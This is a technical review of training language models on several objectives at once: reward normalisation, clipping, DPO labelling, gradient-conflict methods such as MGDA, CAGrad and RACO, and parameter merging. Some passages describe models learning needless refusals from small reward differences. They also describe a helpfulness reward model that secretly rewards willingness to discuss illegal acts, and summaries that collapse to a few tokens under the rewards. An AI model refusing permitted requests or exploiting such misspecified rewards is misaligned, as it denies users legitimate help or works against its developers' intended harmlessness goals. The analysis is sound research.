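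GDPO may control length more tightly because it penalises rare failures more heavily. Suppose one of 16 answers to a maths problem is too long. GDPO gives that answer an advantage of −3.75 for length alone. Under GRPO, if half the answers are correct, length contributes only about −1.5 to −1.8, because variation in correctness increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

A single dangerous answer in a group of safe ones would get the same strong penalty, which a developer would probably want. But GDPO also magnifies differences that don't matter. If every answer to an innocent question is safe and the harmlessness scores differ by only 0.01, normalisation makes those differences count as much as the gap between safe and dangerous answers to another question. If the reward model slightly prefers refusals, as in the yogurt example, this could teach the language model to refuse needlessly.

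### Clipping

Many training methods also limit how much one response can change the model, and it matters whether they add the objectives before or after applying the limit. Golan and colleagues' base method turns each advantage into a number between 0 and 1,

$$\rho(A)=\frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{A}{c},-1,1\right),$$

where clip replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. An image with $\rho=1$ pulls the model towards it as strongly as possible.

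Suppose $c=1$, the weights are equal, and an image has advantages of 2 and 0 on the two objectives. Adding the advantages first gives an average of 1, so $\rho=1$ and the image counts as a complete success, even though it is only average on one objective. Converting each advantage first gives 1 and ½, which average to ¾. The problem is more serious for an image with advantages of 3 and −1. Adding first again gives 1, but converting first gives ½, which is neutral.

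In Golan and colleagues' experiments, adding the rewards first produced nothing between photographs and sketches. At equal weights, the model made realistic pictures, while the version that combined the objectives last made a blend of the two styles. The unequal spread of the two rewards is a likelier cause than clipping, which never took effect. Golan and colleagues set the clipping limit $c$ to 5 and generated 24 images per prompt. In a group of $n$ scores, none can be more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the average, which is 4.8 for 24 images.

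Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same choice in simulated control tasks. They found that adding the advantages first removed 60–65% of their total size, and they recommend clipping each objective's update separately and applying the weights last. Much of this reduction may not be a loss. If an action is one unit better on one objective and one unit worse on another, the two should cancel under equal weights. Where clipping has no effect, both orders produce the same update from the same normalised advantages.

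### Labelling pairs by their weighted reward

Another way to combine objectives is to sample two responses, compute the weighted reward of each, label the one with the higher reward the winner and train on the pair with DPO. MO-ODPO trains on such pairs, and Lee and colleagues list it among the methods that use a single steerable model.

The label records only which response won, so the objective whose scores differ most between responses usually determines the label. If the differences are normally distributed, the label favors the response that scores higher on objective $i$ with probability $\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin c_i$, where $c_i$ is the correlation between the difference on that objective and the weighted difference. The table gives the results for equal weights.

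| Spread of harmlessness scores | Correlation | Label agrees on harmlessness | Label agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as helpfulness | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Same as helpfulness | −0.65 | 64% | 64% |
| Four times as large | 0 | 92% | 58% |
| Four times as large | −0.65 | 93% | 35% |

In the last row, helpfulness has half the weight, but about two thirds of the labels train the model to prefer the less helpful response.

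Labels also change in jumps as the weights change. If one answer is 1 point more helpful and 5 points less harmless than the other, it is labeled as better only when helpfulness has more than 83% of the weight. Raising that weight from 30% to 80% doesn't change the label for this pair.

Normalising the rewards before labelling removes the effect of scale. Lee and colleagues note that MO-ODPO needs known bounds for each reward. A developer can use such bounds to put all the rewards on one range, but two rewards with the same range can still have very different spreads, for instance if one has a few extreme scores. Training can also keep the size of the difference, as MODPO does with its margin.

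### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced outcomes

Even when both rewards have the same scale, a weight of 0.6 does not necessarily produce an outcome 60% of the way along the front. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give a full or a cautious answer, and the full answer is 1 point more helpful and 1 point less harmless. With weight $w$ on helpfulness, the best policy gives the full answer with probability $\sigma((2w-1)/\beta)$.

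| Weight on helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers when $\beta=0.1$ | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Full answers when $\beta=1$ | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% |

With the weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model, changing the user's weight barely affects the trade-off unless the weight is between 0.3 and 0.7.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues saw a similar effect in Deep Sea Treasure, a test in which more valuable treasures take longer to reach. The front has ten points, but they found only eight of them using 101 evenly spaced weights. Every policy was on the true front, and the researchers expect better-chosen weights to find all ten. They found all ten with their budget method, but they tried 303 settings.

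Golan and colleagues tested their steerable image model at 21 evenly spaced weights. Each increase in the weight on sketching raised the sketch score and lowered the photorealism score, so both rank correlations were perfect. But rank correlation shows only that the scores moved in the right direction, and it would be just as high if almost all the movement came in one step.

When one objective is much easier to satisfy than another, even large changes in weight can have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a maths model for correctness and for staying within a length limit, then lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5. At both weights, the share of AIME answers over the limit stayed within 1.3 percentage points of its value at full weight. It rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. Half the weight was enough because the model could easily satisfy the length reward.

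To fix this, they rewarded a short answer only if it was also correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of long answers. A summariser could similarly be rewarded for conciseness only when its summary is faithful. This changes the objective, though, because a short but wrong answer no longer gets a reward for being short.

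When outcomes are unevenly spaced, a developer can train at a few weights, find the largest gap between neighbouring outcomes, and add a weight between the two that produced them. With a steerable model, the developer only needs to relabel the slider so that equal steps produce equal changes in the measured outcome.

### Reward models that measure something else

Normalisation can't help if a reward model measures something other than the objective it is named after. For example, the human labels for summary quality partly reflected length, so some of the weight on quality went to making summaries longer.

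Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, developed a method called Obj-Disco for finding such hidden objectives. It needs the reward scores and copies of the model saved at several stages of training. The method repeats these steps:

1. Find the prompts on which the objectives found so far explain the reward worst.
2. Show a language model how the responses to those prompts changed during training, and ask it to describe the trend in words.
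3. Choose the proposed objective that most improves the prediction of the reward.
4. Keep it only if several AI judges can score it consistently from its description and its scores follow a smooth trend over training.

A simple function, such as a weighted sum, then combines the objectives to predict the reward.

In one representative run on a public reward model for helpfulness, Obj-Disco found three objectives: specific and clear practical advice (weight 0.35), longer responses (0.27), and greater willingness to discuss illegal or unethical acts (0.08). A user who raised the weight on helpfulness would therefore also reward length and permissiveness. If the scores for the three objectives have similar spreads, permissiveness accounts for about 11% of this reward. With 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, about 0.09 of the total weight would then work against the harmlessness objective.

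To check the objectives, the researchers trained new models on them and scored the results with the original reward. They consistently reached more than 90% of the score of a model trained on the original reward itself. This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding a constant to every reward score can bring it closer to 1. It also doesn't check the weights, since two sets of weights can produce similar scores when the objectives are correlated.

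A more informative comparison used human participants, who saw a response from the original trained model and chose the most similar response from four other models. They chose the response from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the best alternative method and 20.6% for the untrained model. So the objectives captured part of what training had done, but far from all of it.

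Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 runs on the helpfulness model. A fixed list of 15 objectives did so in 44.1%, and asking a language model to name the objectives never did. A developer who ran Obj-Disco once would still have about a 40% chance of missing the problem.

### Do reward models distort the weights?

Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that methods with explicit reward models distort the preferences users specify, and they offer RACO, which learns directly from preference pairs, as an alternative. But their experiments compare RACO only with AMoPO and the weighted DPO loss, neither of which uses a reward model. They left out other methods because these need fresh samples during training or don't produce a front. The experiments therefore don't test whether reward models distort preferences, though RACO's better fronts may show that it handles conflicting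 objectives well.

Reward models with different scales could plausibly cause this mismatch. A developer can normalise their scores, but methods without reward models can also distort the weights. In a weighted DPO loss, for example, noisy labels partly cancel one another. Conciseness labels come from word counts and are always consistent, whereas Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers on quality only 77% of the time. If we treat the other 23% as random errors, the quality labels have a net strength of 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54, against 1 for conciseness. At the start of training, equal weights would then act as about 0.35 on quality and 0.65 on conciseness. Chen and colleagues also report that, without an extra limit, the gradient method underlying RACO can move too far towards the objective with the smaller weight.

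A proper test would compare the requested weights with the effective ones. Sample pairs of responses from the reference model, score them on every objective, and calculate $\Delta_\theta$, the shift towards the first response that appears in the DPO loss. Then fit

$$\Delta_\theta=\sum_i b_i\,\frac{r_i(x,y_1)-r_i(x,y_2)}{\sigma_i}+\text{error}.$$

The effective weight on objective $i$ is $b_i/\sum_j b_j$. If training has found the exact best policy for a weighted reward, then $b_i=w_i\sigma_i/\beta$, which agrees with the formula for effective weights above. If a user asked for weights of 0.5 and 0.5 but the two $b_i$ were 2 and 0.5, the effective weights would be 0.8 and 0.2. A negative $b_i$ would mean training had pushed against that objective.

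The comparison should use the same starting model and preference pairs for three kinds of training: with raw reward scores, with normalised scores, and without reward models. If only the raw scores led to large gaps between requested and effective weights, the cause would be the scale of the scores rather than the use of reward models. The test needs scorers that were not used in training and are about equally reliable, because random errors in a scorer make its $b_i$ too small. Human ratings of some of the pairs would help to check the scorers' reliability.

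### What should a weight mean?

These remedies depend on different answers to this question. If a weight is an exchange rate between scores, equal weights mean that one extra point of helpfulness makes up for one lost point of harmlessness. Dividing by the standard deviation would then be a mistake, because an objective with larger differences ought to count for more. Treating weights as exchange rates works well when a point has a fixed value, such as a dollar or a minute of someone's time. Reward-model points have no fixed value because they reflect only how consistently people prefer one response to another, so a spelling mistake that everybody dislikes could lower the score as much as a wrong dose of medicine.

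A weight can also be a share of influence over training, as normalisation and KL budgets are meant to make it. Arbitrary units then no longer matter, but the exchange rate between objectives changes from prompt to prompt if the method normalises within each group. Improvement also isn't proportional to the budget. For small steps and normally distributed scores, a budget of $\epsilon$ allows an objective to improve by about $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ standard deviations on its own. Abdolmaleki and colleagues used budgets of 0.01 and 0.002 to favour one objective over another. The first budget is five times as large, but it allows only 2.2 times as much improvement.

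Most users probably have a point on the front in mind, and expect the middle of a slider to produce a model about halfway between the two extremes. They care about what the model does rather than how training combined its rewards. To offer such a slider, a developer has to measure the front first and then work out which training weights lead to each outcome. This takes more work, but because the measurement comes after training, it corrects for unequal scales, early addition and uneven spacing. It can't correct for a scorer that measures the wrong thing. A slider labelled with the share of dangerous requests the model answers and the share of harmless ones it refuses would be easier to check, and much easier to understand, than one labelled "0.6 harmlessness".

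## Can training improve both objectives when their gradients conflict?

Even when every objective has the right influence, a training step on their weighted sum can improve one objective and worsen another, although a different step would have improved both. Several training methods are designed to find a step that improves both.

Each objective's gradient is a vector in the space of the model's parameters. It points in the direction that raises that objective's loss fastest, so training moves the opposite way. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of two objectives, a small step of size $\eta$ against $g_1$ changes the second loss by about $-\eta\,g_1^\top g_2$. Here $g_1^\top g_2$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of the gradients' matching components. The second loss rises when the inner product is negative, meaning the angle between the gradients is more than 90°. *Proactive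 Gradient Conflict Mitigation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) defines gradient conflict this way.

Chen and colleagues give an example that can be worked by hand, with two prompts and two possible answers to each. The two objectives favour opposite answers on both prompts. The policy has one parameter per prompt, which sets the odds between the two answers. It initially gives the answer favoured by the second objective a probability of 50% on the first prompt and 62% on the second. The gradients are (1, −1.76) and (−1, 0.24), so their inner product is $1\times(-1)+(-1.76)\times0.24=-1.42$, and the angle between them is about 133°.

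If the user sets weights of 0.05 and 0.95, the weighted gradient is (−0.90, 0.14), and a plain step against it lowers the second loss but raises the first. Raising both parameters by the same small amount would lower both losses. On the first prompt, this helps the second objective exactly as much as it hurts the first. On the second prompt, it helps the first objective seven times as much as it hurts the second, because the policy already leans towards the second objective's answer there and the DPO loss magnifies that lean (with $\beta=4$). A small step that lowers both losses exists unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero.

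### MGDA and CAGrad

The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA) finds a move of this kind automatically. It mixes the gradients in whatever proportions make the combined arrow shortest,

$$\min_{\lambda}\left\|\sum_i\lambda_i g_i\right\|\quad\text{with}\quad\lambda_i\ge0,\ \sum_i\lambda_i=1,$$

and steps against the result. If the shortest arrow has length zero, the model is Pareto critical and training stops. Otherwise a small enough step lowers every loss. In the example, the shortest arrow is (−0.38, −0.38), and each loss falls by about $0.29\eta$. The equal rates are no accident. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, proved that MGDA improves all the objectives in the mix equally fast.

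This calculation doesn't use the user's weights, so a user who puts 95% of the weight on harmlessness gets the same step as one who puts 5% on it, and training can stop anywhere on the Pareto front. MGDA also favours objectives with short gradients, since these make the combined gradient shorter. An objective that is almost fully satisfied has a very short gradient, so it can dominate the combination and stall progress on the others.

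*Conflict-averse gradient descent* (CAGrad) stays closer to ordinary training. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) introduced it for networks that learn several tasks at once. Let $g_0$ be the average gradient, or in RACO, Chen and colleagues' method, the user's weighted gradient. CAGrad steps against the arrow $d$ that solves

$$\max_d\,\min_i\,g_i^\top d\quad\text{with}\quad\|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

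Among the update vectors close to $g_0$, CAGrad picks the one that most helps the worst-off objective. The number $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the update can be from $g_0$. At $c=0$, CAGrad is plain gradient descent.

A small $c$ can make it impossible to improve all objectives at once. If the cosine of the angle between an objective's gradient and $g_0$ is below $-c$, every permitted step makes that objective worse. In the example, this cosine is −0.62 for the first objective, so both losses can fall only if $c$ is above 0.62.

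### RACO's algorithm

RACO applies CAGrad to DPO losses and adds a cap. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a minibatch of preference pairs.
2. Compute each objective's DPO loss on these pairs and its gradient $g_i$.
3. Form the weighted gradient $g_0=\sum_i w_i g_i$.
4. Find correction coefficients $p_i$, non-negative and summing to 1, that minimise $G_p^\top g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$, where $G_p=\sum_i p_i g_i$. This is CAGrad's problem in another form. With two objectives, it comes down to solving a quadratic equation.
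5. Cap each coefficient at the user's weight: $\tilde p_i=\min(p_i,w_i)$.
6. Form the capped mix $\tilde G=\sum_i\tilde p_i g_i$, rescale it to length $c\,\|g_0\|$, and add it to $g_0$. If the mix is zero, use $g_0$ alone.
7. Move the parameters a small distance against the result.

The cap, which Chen and colleagues call clipping, exists because CAGrad protects the worst-off objective even when the user gives it little weight. In the example, CAGrad chooses coefficients of 0.69 for the first objective and 0.31 for the second ($c=0.9$ reproduces these numbers). The first objective has a weight of only 0.05, so the cap reduces its coefficient to 0.05 and leaves the second at 0.31.

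| | CAGrad | RACO |
|---|---|---|
| Correction coefficients | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.05, 0.31 |
| Mix of gradients | (0.39, −1.15) | (−0.26, −0.02) |
| Cosine with the weighted gradient | −0.46 | 0.98 |

Without the cap, the correction pulls partly against the weighted gradient. With it, the two point almost the same way. Chen and colleagues then ran plain gradient descent, CAGrad and RACO from the same start:

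| | First loss | Second loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Plain descent, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| RACO, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Plain descent, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

CAGrad is the only method whose first step improves both objectives. RACO's first step hurts the first objective more than plain descent's does, so in this case the cap undoes what CAGrad was designed to do.

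RACO reaches the lowest weighted loss after one step, 0.39, because its step is longer. Its correction points the same way as $g_0$, so adding it makes the step 1.9 times as long as that of plain descent. Plain descent with a step of that length also reaches 0.39.

After 100 steps, all three policies are on the Pareto front to within rounding, but at different points. The probability they give the second objective's answers is about 67% for plain descent, 63% for RACO and 60% for CAGrad. The weighted loss, which represents the trade-off the user asked for, is lowest at about 68%. Plain descent is closest to that point, and the other two are still moving towards it.

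The cap also sometimes has no effect. In this example, whenever $c$ is below about 0.84, CAGrad puts its whole correction on the first objective, with coefficients of 1 and 0. The cap turns these into 0.05 and 0, but the rescaling in step 6 then restores the correction to full length, so the cap changes nothing. Chen and colleagues include this case in their proof among those where clipping has no effect, yet they describe the cap as stopping any objective from counting for more than its assigned importance. They set $c$ to 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8 in their language-model experiments, and at any of those values the cap would have done nothing in their example.

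### What the theorems guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove that if RACO's parameters settle down, they settle at a critical point of the weighted loss $\mathcal{L}_w$, which is therefore also Pareto critical. This is an improvement on MGDA, which may stop at a point that has nothing to do with the weights. But plain gradient descent on the weighted loss comes with the same guarantee. The theorem also limits how steep the weighted loss can remain. If $S_T$ is the smallest squared length of its gradient during the first $T$ steps, and $\theta_0$ is the starting point, then

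$$S_T\le\frac{2}{1-c^2}\cdot\frac{\mathcal{L}_w(\theta_0)}{\eta T}.$$

The bound is tightest at $c=0$, which is plain descent. It is 1.2 times as large at $c=0.4$ and 2.8 times as large at $c=0.8$. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect conflict correction to speed up training, but because it describes the worst case, it doesn't show that RACO is slower in practice either.

According to a second theorem, clipping can make RACO train faster than CAGrad without the cap when there are two objectives. The theorem doesn't compare RACO with plain descent.

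Both proofs assume that every step uses the exact gradient over the whole dataset. The experiments used a minibatch of 64 examples at each step, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof for this case. The difference matters because noise in the gradients also affects the correction coefficients and how often the cap applies.

### Where could RACO's advantage come from?

If the theory doesn't favour RACO over a weighted loss, something else must explain RACO's better Pareto fronts. The ablation on Reddit summaries suggests that clipping contributes to them. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, CAGrad gave large correction coefficients to the less important objective, and clipping them improved the validation margins for both objectives. Across five weight settings, clipping helped most at 0.8 and 0.2 and made little difference at 0.5, where it applied less often.

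The sum of these margins can rise only through pairs in which the better summary is also the shorter one, which points to a simple account of what conflict correction does. At the start of DPO training, let $a$ be the part of the quality gradient that comes from pairs where the objectives agree, and $b$ the part from pairs where they disagree. A disagreeing pair pulls the two objectives in exactly opposite directions, so

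$$g_{\mathrm{qual}}=a+b,\qquad g_{\mathrm{conc}}=a-b.$$

The inner product of the two gradients is $\|a\|^2-\|b\|^2$, so they conflict when the contribution from the disagreeing pairs, $b$, is larger than the contribution from the agreeing pairs, $a$. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, the weighted gradient is $a+0.6b$. If $a$ and $b$ are at right angles, MGDA's step is along $a$ alone, which is equivalent to discarding every pair on which the objectives disagree. CAGrad gives those pairs less weight but doesn't discard them. If $a$ and $b$ are also equally long and $c=0.4$, its step is $1.33a+0.27b$, so the weight on the disagreeing pairs relative to the agreeing ones drops from 0.6 to 0.2.

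On this account, RACO learns mainly from pairs in which one summary is both better and shorter than the other. This is sensible, but a developer could get much the same effect by giving those pairs extra weight in an ordinary weighted loss. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods.

Other explanations are possible. Fine-tuning usually stops long before the weighted loss reaches a critical point, so the result depends on the path training takes, and a method that protects the weaker objective along the way may stop at a better point. Different paths can also end at different critical points when the loss is non-convex. Longer steps may contribute, though probably less than in the toy example, because Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, mostly cancels out changes in a gradient's overall length.

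Tuning may also have helped RACO. Chen and colleagues tried several values of $c$ for each family of models and otherwise used a standard library's default DPO settings. The weighted loss has no $c$, so RACO had one more setting that could be adjusted to fit each model. Small changes around the chosen value may not have mattered much. On Qwen3, values of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 gave similar results, though larger values slightly improved quality and made summaries wordier.

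### Putting gradients on one scale

Differences in scale bias MGDA towards short gradients, much as they distort weights in RLHF. Li and colleagues' method, GAPO, addresses this by dividing each gradient by its length before looking for the shortest mix. A variant with $p=2$ divides by the squared length, which favours objectives with long gradients, on the reasoning that these have more room to improve.

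They trained Mistral-7B with reinforcement learning on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, and scored its answers with the same reward models that they had used in training:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 |

GAPO beats MGDA on both objectives, but with only two objectives, its standard version ($p=1$) always weights the rescaled gradients equally. It rescales them to the same length, and the shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length is half of each, whatever the angle between them. GAPO's improvement over MGDA in this test therefore comes from the rescaling, which is the only difference between the two methods.

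To take account of a user's weights, Li and colleagues drop the search altogether and simply add up the equal-length gradients in the requested proportions. This variant, P-GAPO, did better than a weighted sum of rewards in most cases when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6. At 0.2 and 0.8, the weighted sum of rewards did slightly better. (To save memory, they computed these gradients only for the model's last layer.)

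*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) divides each gradient by its loss instead of its length, then uses the scaled gradients to choose the coefficients for combining the original ones. An objective whose gradient is short relative to its remaining loss gets more weight, because it probably has further to go. In a two-parameter test where both losses have the same best point, this method reached that point in 265 steps, compared with 319 for equal-length gradients and 1,201 for equal weights, while ordinary MGDA stalled.

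The paper describes the method as finding a direction that improves every objective, but this is no longer guaranteed once the method switches back to the original gradients. In Chen and colleagues' example, the losses are 1.41 and 0.41, so the coefficients are 0.66 and 0.34. The combined gradient is (0.32, −1.08), and its inner product with the second objective's gradient is −0.58, so the step makes the second objective worse.

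Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested two small models on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with answers rated for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the best answer in the collection. The main measure was the net win rate, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. MGDA-Decoupled raised it by 2.3 points for Gemma-2-2B and 4.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

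MGDA-Decoupled scored higher than equal weights on all four objectives for both models, but only by 0.3 to 0.7 points on Gemma and 0.3 to 1.4 on Qwen. With about 15,000 test prompts, a single net win rate for instruction following on Gemma has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points from chance alone. The paper tested whether each method improved on the starting model, not whether it beat equal weights. There was also little conflict between the objectives. Harmlessness was not among them, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues note that honesty and truthfulness can be more correlated than conflicting.

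### Avoiding separate gradients

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, argue that comparing gradients takes too much computation for large models. They estimate about $10^{12}$ operations for ten objectives and ten billion parameters, against ten operations for their method, PAMA. These figures overstate the saving, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, so $10^{12}$ operations would train such a model on only about 17 tokens. Most of the overhead comes from computing and storing a separate gradient for each objective. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that the extra comparisons added negligible overhead with four objectives.

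PAMA works with advantages instead, meaning how much better a response scored than expected. It first replaces negative advantages with zero, then looks for the mix of advantages closest to zero. The answer is simply the smallest one:

$$A_{\mathrm{PAMA}}=\min_i\,\max(A_i,0).$$

If a response has advantages of 2 for humour and 0.5 for length, training reinforces it with a strength of 0.5. If it scores below expectation on either, it has no effect on training.

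He and Maghsudi trained GPT-2 to write film reviews that were positive and long, GPT-2 XL to be funny and long-winded, and Llama-2-7B to be harmless and long-winded. They report training curves instead of a single number, and PAMA's curves end above those of a weighted sum and an approximate version of MGDA. But length is easy to combine with these objectives, since a review can be both positive and long.

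In a harder test, *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* trained small models to solve maths problems accurately, clearly and concisely, and found that PAMA failed to learn. The likely reason, given PAMA's formula, is that the conciseness score started at its maximum, so no response could be more concise than expected. The smallest advantage was then zero for every response, however accurate.

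*AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), one of the two methods that Chen and colleagues compared with RACO, doesn't account for gradient conflict. It trains on a weighted sum of preference losses, one each for helpfulness, correctness and instruction following. It needs no reference model because its implicit reward is the average log-probability of a response's tokens. For each objective, the prompt also includes its name and a score.

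AMoPO derives its weights from the model's token probabilities. For each objective, it calculates the mean and variance of these probabilities, draws a random number from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and converts the draws into weights that sum to 1. Objectives on which the model is more confident tend to get more weight. Users can set their own weights only by replacing the sampled ones, which Chen and colleagues would have had to do for their comparison at fixed weights.

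On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, AMoPO brought Qwen2.5-14B a win rate of 63.9%. The best competing method got 59.0%. Little of this lead came from the adaptive weights, as a comparison with equal weights shows:

| Model | Benchmark | Equal weights | Sampled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 57.6% | 58.5% |
| | Arena-Hard | 65.2% | 64.4% |
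| Qwen2.5-14B | AlpacaEval 2 | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| | Arena-Hard | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval 2 | 65.3% | 69.3% |
| | Arena-Hard | 88.4% | 92.0% |

The small gap at 7B and 14B is unsurprising. Average token probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so before random variation the formula can't make one weight more than 2.7 times another. The larger gap at 32B is harder to explain, and it would be worth repeating the experiment with several training runs.

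### Would a well-tuned weighted sum do as well?

In multi-task learning, Kurin and colleagues (2022) and Xin and colleagues (2022) separately reported that well-tuned weighted sums matched specialised optimisers. Both groups attributed the optimisers' apparent gains to comparisons with poorly tuned baselines. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) describes recent studies in which well-chosen fixed weights did as well as complex multi-task optimisers or better. In its own experiments, good weights tended to make the objectives' gradients similar in size, which may explain why they work well. GAPO balances gradient sizes directly.

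Developers can choose whatever weights work best in alignment, as they can in multi-task learning. Alignment weights are supposed to express what the user wants, but developers can relabel them after measuring the Pareto front. A fair test would therefore give the weighted sum a fine grid of weights and a search over learning rates, and give the conflict-aware method no more computing time than that.

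No study of language models covered here fully tests this. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference* comes closest, comparing nine existing methods, including a weighted sum of rewards, smooth Chebyshev scalarisation, MGDA and PAMA. The results depended more on the model than on the method. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on the maths problems rose and then fell under almost every method, while the answers became shorter and clearer. Accuracy fell 14 percentage points from its peak under the weighted sum and 42 under MGDA. On Qwen3-1.7B, it fell 20 points under the weighted sum, the only method with this problem. These comparisons come from single training runs.

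The objection therefore holds on only one of the two models, at least for an untuned weighted sum. The paper's own method, COVER, shows what tuning might achieve. It starts as a weighted sum and raises an objective's weight when training seems to be neglecting it. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, its strongest setting raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%, though conciseness fell somewhat. By the end of training, accuracy had 74% of the total weight, so a fixed sum with more weight on accuracy from the start might have done as well.

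The study also found that one objective could decline even when the gradients did not strongly conflict. COVER therefore tracks a different quantity. For a small step of size $\eta$ on the combined score $s$, the average reward for objective $m$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta r_m\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Cov}\left(r_m,s\right)\right],$$

where the covariance is taken over the model's responses to the same prompt. An objective improves if responses with high combined scores also tend to do well on it. An easy objective, such as brevity, can dominate the combined score and leave a harder one with almost no covariance, so that it stops improving.

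This approach also had limits in summarisation. The researchers trained a model to summarise news articles from the XSum dataset, using a weighted sum of rewards that included coverage and faithfulness. The summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Faithfulness rose, since four tokens leave little room for a false claim, but coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054. The covariance for coverage was negative on only about 2% of prompts, so it gave almost no warning. COVER neither prevented nor reversed the collapse. Changing the reward would probably work better, for example by rewarding faithfulness only in summaries that cover enough of the article.

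## Can one model serve every choice of weights?

A developer who wants to offer users a slider between two objectives could train a separate model for each position on it. Lee and colleagues measured how long this takes for a 7-billion-parameter model on BeaverTails. Eleven runs of multi-objective RLHF, with the weight on each objective going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 per run. With three objectives, the same spacing needs 66 runs, which would take roughly 610 GPU hours and leave the developer with 66 models to store.

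The three main ways round this are to train one model per objective and average the models' parameters, to combine the predictions of several models while they generate text, or to train a single model that takes the weights as an input.

### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one *expert* per objective, all from the same starting model. If expert $i$ has parameters $\theta_i$, the model for weights $w$ has parameters

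$$\theta(w)=\sum_i w_i\theta_i.$$

A new set of weights needs no further training, and the merged model is no larger or slower than a single expert.

A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so merging experts may not work. Rame and colleagues rely on a version of *linear mode connectivity* in which the merged model scores at least as well on every objective as the weighted average of the experts' scores. The property tends to hold when the experts start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it, but not when networks are trained from scratch.

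In tests on summaries with LLaMA-7B, one reward model scored completeness and another scored factuality. The measure was the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, merging two experts did worse than training a separate model for each set of weights (0.367 against 0.340). On Reddit posts, merging did very slightly better (1.176 against 1.186).

Connectivity doesn't guarantee that the merged models are Pareto optimal, however. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and two rewards:

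$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

The experts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so equal weights give a merged model at (2, 0), with rewards of −2 and −5. These beat the averages of the experts' rewards, −4 and −10, so connectivity holds. But the best point for equal weights is (2, −0.6), because the second reward is four times as sensitive to $y$. The merged model isn't on the Pareto front either, since (1.6, −0.26) is better on both objectives, with rewards of about −1.95 and −4.15.

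Bone Soups addresses this by training each expert on a mixture of rewards, with a share $\beta$ on its main objective and the rest divided equally among the others. In the example, experts trained on 60/40 mixtures merge to about (2, −0.58), which is almost exactly right. The merging has to allow for the mixtures. With two objectives, the first expert's coefficient is

$$\lambda_1=\frac{w_1-(1-\beta)}{2\beta-1},$$

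and the second expert's is $1-\lambda_1$. If $\beta=0.7$, a user who asks for weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gets the first expert unchanged. A user who puts all the weight on the first objective gets coefficients of 1.75 and −0.75, so the merged model lies beyond the first expert, on the far side from the second.

This extrapolation may explain why Lee and colleagues found that the front collapses for some values of $\beta$, especially 0.6. At that value, a user who wants only the first objective gets coefficients of 3 and −2. These place the merged model past the first expert by twice the distance between the two experts, where there is little reason to expect connectivity to hold.

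Xie and colleagues chose $\beta$ with short trial runs and then got better results than this suggests. On harmlessness and helpfulness, Bone Soups had a hypervolume of 1.24, compared with 1.06 for Rewarded Soups. On summary preference and faithfulness, Bone Soups had 1.12 and Rewarded Soups had 0.61.

### Mixing predictions during generation

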